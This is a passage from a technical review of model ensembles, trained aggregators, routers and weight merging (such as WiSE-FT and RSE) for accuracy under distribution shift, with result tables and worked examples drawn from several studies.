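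*Robust Online Inference Using Adaptive Model Switching* starts from the same pattern and studies when to switch from a large model to a small custom one. Small models are also much cheaper to run, so switching saves money once they are good enough. These systems need a steady supply of labels from the new data, so they are a poor guide to what an ensemble can do without such labels.

### Ensembles and single models of equal size

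Islam, Khosla and colleagues (2022) asked in *Analyzing Bagging Methods for Language Models* whether an ensemble beats a single model with the same total number of weights. They tested more than 100 configurations on a dataset of yes/no reading questions (BoolQ) and two inference datasets (CommitmentBank and RTE). They used bagging for ensembles of several copies of one base model, and trained each member on the full data when every member had a different base model. They combined the members by averaging their probabilities, which required no further training.

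| Model or ensemble | Weights (millions) | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 81.9% |
| GPT-2 large | 774 | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 medium, RoBERTa-base, RoBERTa-large | 825 | 80.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,558 | 79.5% |
| Two bagged copies of GPT-2 large | 1,548 | 76.8% |
| GPT-2 large and medium, RoBERTa-large, DistilRoBERTa | 1,556 | 84.0% |
| Ten different base models | 1,562 | 75.3% |

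The homogeneous ensemble scored more than 4 points below a single GPT-2 large trained on all the data. Bagging gives each copy of the model fewer distinct examples, which matters more when the training set is small. The four-model heterogeneous ensemble beat GPT-2 XL, a single model of equal size, by 4.5 points. But RoBERTa-large came within about 2 points of the ensemble with less than a quarter of the weights, so size was a poor predictor of performance here.

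Islam and colleagues conclude that their ensembles at best roughly matched single models of the same size. The apparent exception is the heterogeneous ensemble, which scored 84.0%. Part of its lead is probably luck, because this was the highest of over 100 scores on the same test data. Its advantage over RoBERTa-large came entirely from RTE.

The best choice also depended on the task. DeBERTa-v3-large, with 304 million weights, scored 91.4% on RTE and 87.8% on BoolQ, higher than any of the leading ensembles. It averaged only 80.0% because it scored just 60.7% on CommitmentBank. The ten-model ensemble included DeBERTa-v3-large but scored only 76.3% on RTE, so the weaker members cancelled most of DeBERTa-v3-large's advantage.

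Bagging made results more predictable, but it improved accuracy in only half of the 12 combinations of model and task. Across the four large base models, the standard deviation of accuracy between training samples was 4.7 points for single models and 3.5 points for bagged ensembles. All the tests were in distribution. Single runs vary much more on shifted data, so if bagging reduces the variation similarly there, an ensemble could protect against a bad run even if it was only slightly more accurate than an average one.

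### Repeated samples or different models

*Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* is a recent comparison of sources of variety in ensembles of models that handle both images and text. It tests 24 ensembles on 20 datasets. Four take three answers from one model, and the other 20 take one answer from each of several models, which differ in architecture, size, age or whether they reason at length before answering. The ensembles use no task-specific fine-tuning and no trained aggregator. Each model rates its own answer, and the ensemble returns the highest-rated answer.

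The table shows results for one way of rating answers, in which the model judges whether its own answer was correct and the ensemble uses the probability of "True". The figures are the ensemble's margin, in points, over its best member on each dataset, chosen in hindsight.

| Dataset | Three answers from Qwen3.5 (reasoning) | Qwen3.5 (reasoning) and GLM-4.6V | Qwen3.5 (no reasoning) and GLM-4.6V | Four other models |
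| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University exam questions | +1.6 | +3.0 | −5.6 | +0.6 |
| Mathematics with figures | +2.4 | +2.1 | −5.7 | +0.7 |
| Reading text in images | +1.3 | +0.9 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Resisting harmful requests | +0.7 | −3.7 | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| Open questions from users | +2.7 | −2.4 | −11.2 | −3.5 |

Combining three answers from one model beat the best single answer every time. Combining answers from different models sometimes gained as much, but it also lost up to 11 points. Ratings from one model are on the same scale, but a rating of 0.9 can mean different things when it comes from different models.

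The self-check's choice between models can be arbitrary. Another version of it apparently followed the stronger model in one pair and the weaker model in the other. On the exam questions, the non-reasoning Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V had a joint score of 72.5%, close to Qwen's own 72.3%. With the reasoning version of Qwen, the joint score was 62.4%, close to GLM's own 62.5%.

The study recommends starting with repeated answers from one strong model, and using a mixture only when the conditions of use are well understood. It adds that someone who knows those conditions and can train a model might do better to fine-tune a single model. However, its evidence concerns ensembles that don't use labels, while Morishita and colleagues' combiner relied on labels to turn the weakest pool into the strongest.

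In *Stacking Large Language Models is All You Need*, Nasser, Trad and Chehab (2025) train the aggregator and compare close analogues of all three kinds. To detect phishing links, they stack one language model's answers to several prompts, several models' answers to one prompt, and several models' answers to several prompts. The aggregators range from logistic regression to BERT, with or without the link as an input. The stacked ensembles consistently beat the individual models, but those are prompted chat models, so the results don't show a gain over plain fine-tuning. When BERT also reads the link, some of the improvement may come from classifying the link itself, as with the embedding in Akasukpe and colleagues' pipeline.

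### No three-way test on unseen data

Mixed ensembles can be useful when a distribution shift makes training difficult. *AssayBench* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the results of biological experiments, has different distributions in its training, validation and test data. Its researchers found it difficult to train a model that beat untuned frontier language models, and an ensemble of those untuned models worked best. Their first ensembles combined many models with individually fitted weights and data from similar training examples, but they overfitted. The final version gave equal weight to three models, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4. Because none of these was fine-tuned for the task, the result is evidence for a small mixed ensemble but not for a hybrid of fine-tuned models.

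No known study trains homogeneous, heterogeneous and hybrid ensembles with stacking and compares them all with plain fine-tuning on the same unseen data. Any ranking of the three therefore relies on comparing studies that use different base models, aggregators and baselines. Morishita and colleagues tested stacking only on familiar data, and Eisenstein and colleagues tested on shifted data without stacking.

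A direct comparison of the three kinds would need ensembles of equal size and the same labelled examples for each aggregator. Otherwise a 15-member hybrid could beat a five-member heterogeneous ensemble just by being larger. The comparison would also need several complete repetitions, because the differences between pools in Morishita and colleagues' results are often no larger than the differences between runs.

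## What happens to a trained aggregator when the data change

A trained aggregator learns from labelled examples which ensemble members to rely on. If all those examples come from familiar data, it may rely on the wrong members when the data change, even when other members would do better.

Suppose member A is right on 95% of familiar examples but only 50% of new ones, while member B is right on 85% and 80%. On a yes-or-no task with independent errors, they disagree on 18.5% of the familiar examples, and A is right in 77% of those cases. An aggregator that receives only the two labels therefore does best on familiar data by choosing A's label whenever they disagree. Its answers then always match A's, so it scores 95% on familiar data and 50% on new data, 30 points below B alone.

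On the new data, A and B disagree on half of the examples. A user could tell from that increase that something had changed, but not which member had become unreliable. Using the members' probabilities would help if A became much less confident on the new data, but in Kumar and colleagues' experiments confidence fell less than accuracy.

Whether fitted weights help or harm on new data depends mostly on whether the members keep their relative strengths, for example whether A remains the better member.

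### Routers on unseen tasks

Routers, which learn from past results which language model to use for each query, can do poorly on tasks they weren't trained on. In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025), two existing routers, RouterDC and GraphRouter, averaged 44.6% and 52.5% on three tasks that were not in their training data. Always using the largest model scored 64.5%, and the paper's own router scored 66.1%. Routers are also meant to save money, so part of the two routers' deficit may come from choosing cheaper models.

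In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) tested a common kind of router, which finds the training queries closest in meaning to a new one and uses the model that did best on them. They left one family of tasks out of training at a time and tested the router on it. They scored each choice by accuracy minus a penalty for cost, averaged over 13 sizes of penalty. The router did no better than always using the single model that did best on the training tasks. It scored 0.662 on one benchmark and 0.753 on another, compared with 0.662 and 0.758 for the single model.

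About 80% of a new query's 100 nearest neighbours came from a single family of training tasks. That family was rarely the one whose results best predicted which model to use. Two exam questions can be similar in topic or format and still be answered best by different models.

The same nearest-neighbour rule made a more useful router, scoring 0.701 and 0.773, when Torti and colleagues compared queries by the internal state of a Qwen model after processing them. Routers do not always fail on new data. In *VL-RouterBench* (2025), which covers models that handle images and text, RouterDC scored 73.3 on familiar datasets and 68.9 on unseen ones, on the benchmark's own scale.

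### Unstable weights

Near-identical members also make fitted weights unreliable, as in the hybrid pools described earlier, and the size of the problem can be calculated. Suppose a linear combiner gives two members the weights w₁ and w₂, and their predictions have equal variance and correlation r. With ordinary least squares, the uncertainty in the two weights' sum and difference is

variance of (w₁ + w₂) ∝ 1/(1 + r), variance of (w₁ − w₂) ∝ 1/(1 − r).

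The labelled examples determine the pair's total weight fairly well, but provide little information about how to divide it. The ratio of the two variances, (1 + r)/(1 − r), is the condition number of this small problem, and it rises from 3 when r is 0.5 to 99 when r is 0.98. When the ratio is high, replacing a few labelled examples can change the weights completely.

*CORE-STACK+* (Mohammad, 2026) describes this problem for image models that share pretraining data or a similar design. Classifiers fine-tuned from one base model have even more in common, so they probably have it too.

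Regularisation, which penalises large weights, limits the instability. Ridge regression adds λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the training loss, which changes the condition number to (1 + r + λ)/(1 − r + λ). When r is 0.98, setting λ to 0.1 lowers the condition number from 99 to about 17. Lasso instead penalises the weights' absolute values and sets many weights to exactly zero. If two members are nearly identical, it may keep either one.

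Another solution is to remove near-duplicates before fitting. *Regularized Meta-Learning for Improved Generalization* (Mohammad and Meherab, 2026) did this with 45 models that predicted exam scores from tabular data. Dropping eight models whose predictions correlated above 0.95 with those of a more accurate model reduced the condition number from about 847 to 392. Ridge and lasso then had almost identical errors, 8.583 and 8.584, although lasso had set 68% of the weights to zero. Very different weights can therefore fit familiar data equally well. All the errors were measured in distribution, so they don't show which set of weights would perform better on out-of-distribution data.

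Regularisation doesn't solve the problem with A and B, because A's high weight is correct for the familiar data. If the weights must add up to 1, a ridge penalty pulls them towards equality, and a strong enough penalty produces a plain average. This limits the aggregator's reliance on A without identifying B as the better member.

### Preparing for a different mix of labels

Ordinary fitting minimises the average loss over the labelled examples, so common labels have the most influence. Several methods instead choose weights that should still work if the mix of labels changes. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) repeatedly raises the importance of the labels with the highest loss. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) can treat each label's examples as a separate environment and look for weights that work across all of them. Structure-informed risk minimisation (SRM) also optimises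 for a worst case, but bases each label's importance on a graph of how similar the labels' predictions are.

Methods that prepare for the worst label mix within a fixed range depend on the choice of range. If the range is too narrow, it may not include the real shift, and if it is too wide, guarding against unlikely mixes may make the weights less accurate. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin, 2026) introduces RSE, a method that doesn't need a range. RSE sets an acceptable level of loss and then minimises how quickly the loss can rise above it as the label mix changes.

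The calculation has five steps:

1. Measure the risk for each label. The risk Rⱼ is the ensemble's average Brier score on examples whose correct label is j. With weights wₘ and member predictions fₘ,

Rⱼ(w) = 1 − 2 Σₘ wₘ × (average probability that member m gives to label j) + Σₐ Σ_b wₐw_b × (average of fₐ·f_b).

This is a quadratic function of the weights. The averages don't depend on the weights, so RSE calculates them once and no longer needs the individual examples.

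2. Set a target τ, somewhat above the average risk on the familiar label mix, q₀.

3. Calculate the fragility κ, the smallest number for which

   risk under mix q ≤ τ + κ × D(q, q₀)

   holds for every possible mix q. Here D(q, q₀) = Σⱼ qⱼ log(qⱼ/q₀ⱼ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the mix hasn't changed.

4. Find the worst-case mix. Each label's share is proportional to q₀ⱼ × e^(Rⱼ/κ), so labels with a high risk become more common.

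5. Find the weights that minimise the risk under the worst-case mix plus (c/2)‖w − w_old‖², with no negative weights and a total of 1. The added term keeps each change small and guarantees a single solution even when members are nearly identical. Return to step 3 until the weights barely change.

When τ is only slightly above the average risk, fragility is roughly the variance of the labels' risks divided by twice the gap between τ and the average risk. An ensemble is therefore fragile if its risk is much higher on some labels than on others.

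Suppose 90% of the familiar reviews are positive. Member A gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on every positive review and 0.3 on every negative one, while member B gives it 0.7 and 0.8. If τ is 0.12, the worst-case mix for the ordinary weights contains 15% negative reviews instead of 10%. Repeating the steps leads to roughly equal weights.

| | Ordinary fitted weights | RSE weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
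| Weight of A and of B | 0.72 and 0.28 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Probability of the correct label, positive reviews | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Probability of the correct label, negative reviews | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Brier score with 10% negative reviews | 0.107 | 0.112 |
| Brier score with 20% negative reviews | 0.165 | 0.145 |
| Fragility | 1.27 | 0.72 |

The ordinary weights mislabel every negative review, which has little effect on the overall score while such reviews are rare. RSE labels both positive and negative reviews correctly, though its score on the familiar mix of reviews is slightly worse.

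### Results with a changed label mix

Cetinkaya and colleagues tested RSE with eight open language models of up to 24 billion parameters, which they prompted without examples and did not fine-tune. They used SST-5, which contains film reviews with five levels of sentiment, and TREC, which contains questions of six types. They fitted the ensemble weights on the familiar label mix, then tested them on sets with a growing share of the label on which the models were least accurate on average, up to a set where every example had that label.

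| Accuracy | SST-5, original mix | SST-5, hardest label only | TREC, original mix | TREC, hardest label only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 52.1% | 25.1% | 77.6% | 61.7% |
| Ordinary fitted weights | 52.9% | 28.3% | 78.5% | 67.1% |
| Group DRO | 50.0% | 32.5% | 77.5% | 69.9% |
| RSE | 48.0% | 36.3% | 77.6% | 72.0% |
| Best single member on the original mix | 52.9% | 26.9% | 77.2% | 67.2% |
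| Best single member on the hardest label | 39.4% | 35.3% | 70.6% | 70.0% |

Ordinary fitted weights did better than equal weights even in the extreme test. Unlike in the case of A and B, only the frequency of the labels changed. Each member still recognised a given label as well as it had on the familiar data, so much of what the aggregator had learned still applied.

In the extreme test, RSE scored 8.0 points higher than ordinary fitted weights on SST-5 and 4.9 points higher on TREC. It beat the member that someone would have chosen using familiar data by 9.4 and 4.8 points, but beat the best member chosen in hindsight by only 1.0 and 2.0 points.

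This protection lowered the score by 4.9 points on the original SST-5 mix and by 0.9 on TREC. On SST-5, RSE still scored lower than ordinary weights when examples of the hardest label replaced 31% of the original mix (44.2% against 45.3%), but it scored higher when they replaced 45% (42.5% against 41.7%). A test set with only one label is also very artificial, since a program that always returned that label would score 100%.

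Averaged over all 11 label mixes, RSE scored 40.3% on SST-5, compared with 39.9% for the best single member. On TREC, RSE scored 74.1% and the best single member scored 71.3%.

Accuracy barely changed when Cetinkaya and colleagues added four slightly altered copies of the most accurate model to the pool. RSE's average accuracy stayed at 74.1% on TREC and fell from 40.3% to 40.2% on SST-5, but ordinary fitted weights also lost only 0.1 and 0.2 points, respectively. Both methods rule out negative weights, which may prevent most of the damage from near-duplicates. The same restriction also helped in the StackingNet tests when labels were scarce.

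### Results on natural shifts

Two further tests used shifts that were not made by changing the label mix. On CivilComments, the toxic-comment dataset from WILDS, Cetinkaya and colleagues measured accuracy overall and for whichever of eight demographic groups had the lowest accuracy. On HuffPost, they fitted weights to news headlines from 2012–2015 and tested them on headlines from 2016–2018. The last row of the table gives the result of the best member, chosen separately for each column from the test results.

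| Accuracy | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, overall | HuffPost, worst year | HuffPost, overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RSE | 59.7% | 72.1% | 77.2% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 57.7% | 70.6% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Ordinary fitted weights | 56.8% | 70.1% | 76.8% | 78.1% |
| IRM | 56.5% | 69.8% | 77.0% | 78.4% |
| SRM | 55.1% | 68.8% | 77.0% | 78.4% |
| Best single member | 58.6% | 71.6% | 76.9% | 78.2% |

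RSE had the highest score in every column, but it beat the best member by at most 1.1 points. Weights fitted in the ordinary way scored below the best member in every column. Training for a worst case did not always improve the results either, since Group DRO did worse than ordinary fitting on HuffPost.

RSE's theory covers these shifts only in part. Its guarantee applies when the label mix changes but the texts with each label stay the same. Cetinkaya and colleagues extend it to changes in the proportions of other fixed groups, such as topics, provided the data within each group stay the same. If member A fails on tweets because it has only learned from long reviews, a fragility calculated from those reviews won't reveal the failure.

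The choice of target, τ, may also favour RSE. Cetinkaya and colleagues set τ separately for each dataset, near the highest value their method could handle, but kept the competing methods at previously published settings. On SST-5, RSE overtook Group DRO and IRM under severe shift only when τ was above about 0.75. A high target makes sense for someone who expects a severe shift, but the severity is hard to know in advance without labels for the new data.

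The study has no plain fine-tuning baseline. This matters on CivilComments, where Koh and colleagues' small fine-tuned model had an average accuracy of 92.2%, 20 points above RSE's ensemble of much larger prompted models. The worst-group figures aren't comparable, because Koh and colleagues also divided the groups by whether the comments were toxic.

### When the input changes

In another experiment, the input itself changed. Each model had to find a letter hidden among 500 tokens of meaningless text. Cetinkaya and colleagues fitted the weights on sequences with the letter at the end, then tested them on sequences with the letter in the middle, where language models often overlook information.

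| Method | Accuracy on shifted sequences |
| --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 40.1% |
| Equal weights | 48.6% |
| Weights proportional to accuracy | 55.1% |
| Ordinary fitted weights | 80.1% |
| Group DRO | 81.7% |
| RSE | 86.7% |
| Best single member | 79.3% |

Equal weights failed here because most members did badly in the middle of a sequence. The weights fitted on the easier sequences still worked, so they must have favoured members that could also handle the new position. RSE's 7.4-point margin over the best member is its largest in the study.

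But the researchers had replaced Gemma-3-12B, one of their usual eight models, because it was unusually good at this task and would have hidden the effect they wanted to study. The best single model available to a real user could therefore have scored higher than 79.3%.

### Combining confidence scores

Trained combinations transferred well in a related problem, detecting a language model's false answers. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) trained a small classifier on answers they had marked as right or wrong. The classifier combines several measures of confidence in each answer into one score. One type of measure is based on how well the model's answers agree when it is asked the same question ten more times. Others are based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens or on the model's judgment of its own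 answer.

The tests used answers from two Gemini 2.5 models and two GPT-4o models on mathematics, factual questions, reading comprehension, code and longer texts. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. On data like the training data, the best trained combination of scores beat the best single score in 30 of 32 settings. For example, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on one set of mathematics problems, the combination reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.83 for the best single score.

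Chauhan and colleagues then trained the classifier on one dataset and tested it on another from the same domain, such as a second set of mathematics problems. The classifier's combined score beat the best single score in 23 of 28 transfers, tied in two and lost in three. Its AUROC was at most 0.03 lower than that of a classifier trained on examples from the test dataset, and in 13 settings it was no lower.

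Chauhan and colleagues picked the best single score using test data, which favours the single score, but they also reported the best of four kinds of classifier for each setting, which favours the combination. They didn't test transfers between domains, for example from mathematics to factual questions.

This is also only indirect evidence about ensembles of fine-tuned models, because the inputs describe one model's answer and do not come from several classifiers. Agreement between repeated answers probably indicates reliability in much the same way on two sets of mathematics problems, but the relative accuracy of two classifiers may change more between datasets.

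Logistic regression with a ridge penalty was the most dependable classifier and often needed only 100 to 200 labelled answers. Gradient boosting sometimes got worse with more training data. Its AUROC on GPT-4o mini's answers to questions about rivers, for example, fell from 0.674 to 0.663 as the training set grew.

### Fewer fitted parameters

*AssayBench* shows how an aggregator with many adjustable parts can fail to transfer to new data. Its task is to list the 100 genes most likely to affect the outcome of a laboratory experiment. Experiments published in 2021 form the validation set, and later ones form the test set. The researchers had a language model repeatedly rewrite a program for combining several models' lists to maximise the validation score. The best programs scored up to about 25% higher than Gemini 3 Pro on the validation set but had almost no advantage on the test set.

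One likely reason is that the validation and test sets contain different mixes of experiments, and a program that suits one mix may not suit the other. About 73% of the validation entries concern responses to drugs, chemicals or the environment, compared with 43% of the test entries. Infection experiments make up about 8% of the validation entries and 32% of the test entries.

The final ensemble of three equally weighted models is much simpler. A gene's score is

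Σ 1/(K + rank),

where the sum runs over the three models' lists and K is a constant tuned on the validation set. A high place on one list counts for a lot, but a gene can also score well by appearing fairly high on all three.

| Experiments | Gemini 3 Pro | Ensemble | Relative difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Validation (2021) | 0.172 | 0.186 | +9% |
| Test (after 2021) | 0.157 | 0.163 | +4% |
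| Newest (from September 2025) | 0.111 | 0.109 | −2% |

On this scale, 0 means no better than a random list and 1 is perfect. The simpler ensemble kept part of its advantage on the test set, whereas the evolved programs lost nearly all of theirs. The simpler ensemble had no advantage on the newest experiments, but there are only 19 of those, so a 2% difference could easily be chance.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) combined language models on out-of-distribution text and also found that no other weighting it tried beat equal weights. The alternatives were several rules that changed each model's weight at every token, based on how uncertain the model was or how far it differed from the ensemble. These rules were fixed formulas, so the result is weak evidence about weights fitted to labelled examples.

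### Fitting and checking weights on new data

The weights can be refitted on a small labelled sample of the new data without fine-tuning the members again. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *When Does Dynamic Ensembling Pay Off?*, studied this with models that predict numbers from tables of data. Each pool had five members of different types, including boosted trees and a small neural network, and there were 512 labelled examples of the shifted data.

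One study compared a single set of weights for all inputs with separate weights for eight regions of the data. Separate weights can help if, for instance, different members remain accurate in different regions. But each region then has, on average, only an eighth of the labelled examples. In simulated data, separate weights began to do better than a single set somewhere between 128 and 256 labelled examples.

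Disagreement among the members did not predict whether separate weights would help. Across 12 real shifts, its rank correlation with the actual gain was 0.02. Fitting the aggregator with and without separate weights on part of the labelled sample, then comparing the two on the rest, predicted the gain much better, with a correlation of 0.98. That correlation fell to 0.83 when Zhou and Lin added four more shifts.

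They also built a safeguard for deciding which aggregator to use. It starts from a single set of non-negative weights fitted to 215 of the labelled examples and tests more complex aggregators on another 92. It accepts one only if the lower end of a confidence interval for its improvement is above zero. In 12 new runs, the safeguard never chose an aggregator that did worse than the simple weights. It twice accepted input-dependent weights, which reduced the error by 11% and 16%, and it rejected an aggregator whose error would have been more than 30 times that of the simple weights.

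The same kind of check would work for classifiers. With 92 labelled examples of the new data, the measured accuracy of an aggregator that always sides with A would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. That error is small enough to establish that the aggregator is far less accurate than B, which is right 80% of the time.

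## Whether one larger or merged model does as well

An ensemble has to run several models on every input, even when their predictions are weighted well. A single larger model might do as well on new data at the same cost, and so might one model made by merging the parameters of several. To compare them fairly, we need to separate a general gain in accuracy from extra resistance to distribution shift.

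### The line between familiar and shifted accuracy

Effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted data beyond what in-distribution accuracy predicts, makes that separation. The prediction usually comes from a line fitted to many ordinary models:

Φ⁻¹(acc_out) = a × Φ⁻¹(acc_in) + b.

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale, different models' results often lie close to a straight line.

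In an invented example, a is 1 and b is −0.4.

| | In-distribution accuracy | Predicted accuracy under shift | Actual accuracy under shift | Effective robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single model | 90% | 81.1% | 81.1% | 0 |
| Ensemble A | 92% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 0 |
| Ensemble B | 92% | 84.3% | 86.0% | 1.7 points |

Ensemble A gains 2 points over the single model on familiar data and 3.2 points on shifted data. Despite the larger gain under shift, its effective robustness is zero, because a larger single model that scored 92% on familiar data would also be expected to reach 84.3% under shift. Only ensemble B does better under shift than such a model would be expected to.

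Abe and colleagues fitted such lines to 137 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories) and 78 trained on ImageNet (1,000 categories). They also trained five copies each of 13 network designs, differing only in starting weights and data order, and formed ensembles by averaging the probabilities of four copies at a time. The ensembles fell on the same line as the single networks, and lines fitted separately to the two groups had coefficients that differed by at most 1%. Results were similar for log loss and Brier scores.

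Abe and colleagues sorted the 137 and 78 networks into groups of similar in-distribution accuracy and combined four random networks from each group. These ensembles of mixed designs had no effective robustness either.

In one comparison, an ensemble of four small networks and a single wider network had almost the same Brier score, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected version of its test set. Both improved on a single small network for mostly the same pictures. The correlation between their gains was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new test set.

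The study also weakens the case for using disagreement as a sign that data is unfamiliar. Members disagreed more on shifted images, but they were also less certain individually. When Abe and colleagues compared images on which the members were equally uncertain, disagreement was nearly the same for familiar and shifted data.

These results show that a larger model can match an ensemble's gain. The ensembles also improved on their average member, both in and out of distribution. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, since training one model to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward.

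The evidence also comes from images, and the networks in each comparison were trained on the same labelled pictures. Combining language models with different pretraining data might help more. The closest test on text is *EnsemW2S*, in which ensembles of 3-billion-parameter models roughly matched a single 7-billion-parameter model on most out-of-distribution tests. An ensemble of three or more of these models has at least 9 billion parameters to run, more than the single larger model.

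### Fine-tuned language models on the line

Fine-tuned language models can also fall on a common line. In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 11 base models, including versions of GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 with 125 million to 7 billion weights. They trained some on MNLI and tested them on SNLI, another inference dataset. They trained others on SQuAD, which has questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested them on SQuAD-Shifts, which has similar questions about newer Wikipedia articles, news stories, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews.

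On each shift, models fine-tuned from different base models all lay on the same line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy. This surprised Saxena and colleagues, because image models with different pretraining data often lie on different lines. They suspect that the language models' pretraining data were more alike. If no base model is unusually robust for its accuracy, an ensemble has less to gain from mixing base models.

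The study's main purpose was to predict accuracy on new data without labels for that data. The rate at which two models agree can also follow a line, and under the right conditions this line matches the accuracy line. In the example above, a pair of models on the line might agree on 92% of familiar examples and 84.3% of new ones. With enough such pairs, a user can fit a and b without labels for the new data, then predict that a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data will score 81.1% on new data.

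With several base models in the pool, the predictions were off by an average of 2.9% of the true score on SNLI and 1.6% to 6.3% on the four SQuAD shifts. With one base model, the error depended on what varied between runs. The table shows the average percentage error for GPT-2 Medium on the SQuAD shifts and OPT-125M on SNLI.

| What differed between runs | Amazon reviews | Reddit posts | SNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
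| Starting weights of the final layer | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Data order | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Training sample (a random 10%) | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

When only the data order or the sample changed, the models agreed on the new data more often than their accuracy would predict, so they must have shared many errors there. This is a reason to give every member of a homogeneous ensemble a new random final layer. But Saxena and colleagues tuned the models very lightly, and they expect the source of randomness to matter less with longer training. They also didn't combine the models' answers, so their study doesn't show whether an ensemble of language models would lie on the line.

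A common line seems hard to reconcile with McCoy and colleagues' BERT runs, which were almost equally accurate on MNLI but differed enormously on parts of HANS. Part of the explanation is that Saxena and colleagues tested a wider range of models. They varied the length of training to get both weak and strong models, and across such a range accuracy on one dataset can predict accuracy on another quite well. The BERT runs all have nearly the same MNLI accuracy, so a line would predict nearly the same HANS result for each of them.

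The kind of distribution shift matters more. Many of the same shortcuts probably work in both MNLI and SNLI, but they fail on much of HANS. Models' scores on two datasets can fall along a line only if changes that improve a model on the first also tend to improve it on the second. Saxena and colleagues note that the correlation is also missing for some natural shifts, such as tissue images from different hospitals.

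When accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data have a reliable linear relationship, the ensemble member that does best on familiar data is probably also the best on new data, and a larger model is a serious alternative to an ensemble. Without that relationship, a higher score on familiar data doesn't guarantee a higher score on new data for either the single member or the larger model. Plotting how often models agree on unlabelled data is an easy first check for the relationship, though Saxena and colleagues warn against relying on it alone.

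### Averaging the tuned and untuned weights

A merged model costs no more to run than one of its parts. The best-known merge for robustness is WiSE-FT, which Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. It averages each weight of the fine-tuned model, θ₁, with the corresponding weight of the untuned model, θ₀:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

An α of 0 gives the untuned model and an α of 1 gives the fine-tuned one. If fine-tuning changed only a linear final layer, averaging the weights is exactly the same as averaging the two models' scores, because the scores are a linear function of that layer's weights. If fine-tuning changed weights throughout the network, the two methods are no longer equivalent. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually gives a model no better than a random network, but fine-tuning tends to keep the weights close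 enough to those of the untuned model that the averaged models work well.

Wortsman and colleagues tested the method on CLIP, the image model that Lin and colleagues later used for BANG.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Merged, α = 0.75 | 87.0% | 74.1% |
| Merged, α = 0.4 | 86.2% | 77.3% |

With α at 0.4, merging scored 8.7 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning under distribution shift and did no worse on ImageNet. It also beat the untuned model, so it did more than undo the damage from fine-tuning. Both values of α shown here gave good results, but a user can't tell which is better without labels for the new data.

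WiSE-FT needs an untuned model that can already do the task. CLIP can classify pictures from a written description of each category, and a large language model can answer from a prompt, but RoBERTa can't classify reviews before fine-tuning because its final layer starts with random weights. In *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025), merging with α at 0.5 improved every fine-tuning method on DomainNet, a set of pictures in different styles that untuned CLIP classifies well, but made them worse on wildlife camera photographs, which untuned CLIP classifies poorly.

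The same paper reports results for Model Soups, which averages the weights of several fine-tuned versions of one base model. This is the closest one-model substitute for a homogeneous ensemble, and it was the most accurate method on clean and corrupted CIFAR-100 images. Neither kind of merge can replace a heterogeneous ensemble, because models with different architectures, such as RoBERTa and Llama, have no corresponding weights to merge.

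With LoRA, it is enough to scale the adapter, which gives merged weights of W₀ + αBA.

Recent tests on language and speech models have given mixed results. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied WiSE-FT to Gemma and Qwen models trained on mathematics. The merged models solved more problems when given several attempts at each. They were also better starting points for reinforcement learning, reaching higher single-attempt accuracy with less data. This suggests that merging restores some variety in a model's answers, which is a different benefit from accuracy on a new kind of text.

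Two tests from November 2026 are less favourable to merging. In *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026), a merged speech recogniser got 8.71% of words wrong on an outside Turkish dataset, which was worse than the better of its two source models (7.95%) but better than the other (9.18%). *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) adapted a Qwen model to search for videos by the order of events. At the same level of general search ability, merging did worse than a training objective designed for the task. Adding a term to the training loss to preserve general ability gave about the same result as merging afterwards, without having to choose α.

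### Combining layers instead of models

Staying close to the untuned model also assumes that its features suit the task. Roh, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *LEVI* that pretraining can leave a model with spurious cues. In a linear model, fine-tuning can't change the weight of a feature that is zero in every fine-tuning example, because the gradient for that weight is zero. A misleading cue from pretraining can therefore survive fine-tuning, and fine-tuning may add another from the new data.

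LEVI combines a large pretrained model with a small network trained from scratch:

1. The large model processes the input, and LEVI takes the outputs of several of its layers, both early and late.
2. The small network processes the same input.
3. For each chosen layer, an "adapting layer" receives that layer's output together with the small network's output and makes a prediction.
4. Training minimises the average loss of all these predictions.

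If the large model stays frozen, training changes only about 2 million weights, but in the main experiments Roh and colleagues also fine-tuned half of its layers.

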